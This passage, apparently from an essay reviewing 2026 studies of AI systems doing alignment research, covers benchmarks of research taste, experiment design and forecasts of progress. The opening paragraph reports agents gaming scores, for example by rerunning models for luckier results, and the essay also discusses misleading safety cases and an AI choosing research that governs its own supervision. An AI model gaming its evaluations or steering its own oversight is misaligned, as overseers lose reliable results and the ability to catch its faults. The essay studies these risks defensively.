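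Agents sometimes tried to cheat. The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as a success. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes further problems in three projects at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents also tended to raise the score in ways that did not serve the purpose of the task.

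A good score is therefore a weaker result than a proof in Lean, even when nobody cheats. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage research could produce safety cases that wrongly convince people a dangerous system is safe. The risk is greatest for work that people find hard to judge, and the ten benchmarks leave out that kind of work.

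### Choosing the problem

Someone has to decide which problems deserve a benchmark or a formal statement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make this sort of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. On the final test of 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

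Guessing would get about 46 of the 92 pairs right, give or take 5. Fable 5 got about 55, so it may have had some skill, but most models did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, it is hard to tell which models are better judges.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached the human figure of 77% by keeping only judgements that a researcher felt strongly about after discussion, and pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. The test therefore covers the clearest cases, and one expert's opinion on an ordinary pair of proposals may be worth little. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had the resources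 to form a considered view.

Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill did not affect the result. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 against the best human expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but perhaps only slightly.

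*TasteVal* and *TASTE* test different parts of research, so their results don't contradict each other. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division within a single political science study, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They asked 19 models to propose research on American politics, and graders compared the proposals with summaries of papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. Graders rated almost all the OpenAI and Anthropic models released in 2026 above the published work on research design, but they usually thought Snyder had asked the better question.

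But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in their field is defined well enough to serve as a target for a model. If it isn't, the humans' lead may partly reflect taste that other people would not share.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in models. It gave them the research literature up to 2025, asked for proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers fairly well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, the comparison measures how closely proposals resemble what people did next, and a proposal could be better because it differs.

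### How long people should keep the job

These results suggest that people who work on alignment should spend more time choosing problems, stating them and deciding whether an answer is relevant. An hour spent on a clear formal statement may now save thousands of hours of AI work on the wrong question, while an hour spent on a proof would probably duplicate work that an AI system can do faster. Mathematicians who want to help could, for example, look for a weaker stability condition for the debate theorems and identify which real arguments satisfy it.

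The advantage may not last. Sherburn found that the multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the newer rate it would grow sixteenfold in a year. But when Sherburn measured the models' final scores instead of their efficiency, there was no recent acceleration, and the doubling time was 14.6 months, or about 77% growth a year. A forecast therefore depends heavily on the measure, and neither measure covers the choice of problems.

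Models could improve more slowly at that choice, because they learn less from experts who agree 53% of the time than from a proof checker that is always right. But Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. So a funder shouldn't base a ten-year training programme on the assumption that people will always be better at this.

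People also should not leave the choice of alignment problems entirely to a model as soon as it wins on a test like *TASTE*. An alignment problem's relevance depends partly on what people want from AI systems and which risks they will accept. A model might predict these preferences very well, but if it also chose the research that determines how people supervise models, its own faults could go unnoticed. People would need an independent way to check its choices, even if their own choices would be worse.

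AI systems can already help test problem statements. Before publishing a formal problem, a list-maker could ask several AI solvers for the simplest proof or disproof they can find. Aristotle's proof for problem 124 was in effect such a test, and it exposed the missing condition within hours. For a problem scored by a benchmark, the list-maker could ask agents to reach a high score in ways that users would dislike, then tighten the rules and repeat the test. Somebody still has to read the results and decide which are unwelcome, but that is much easier with an example.
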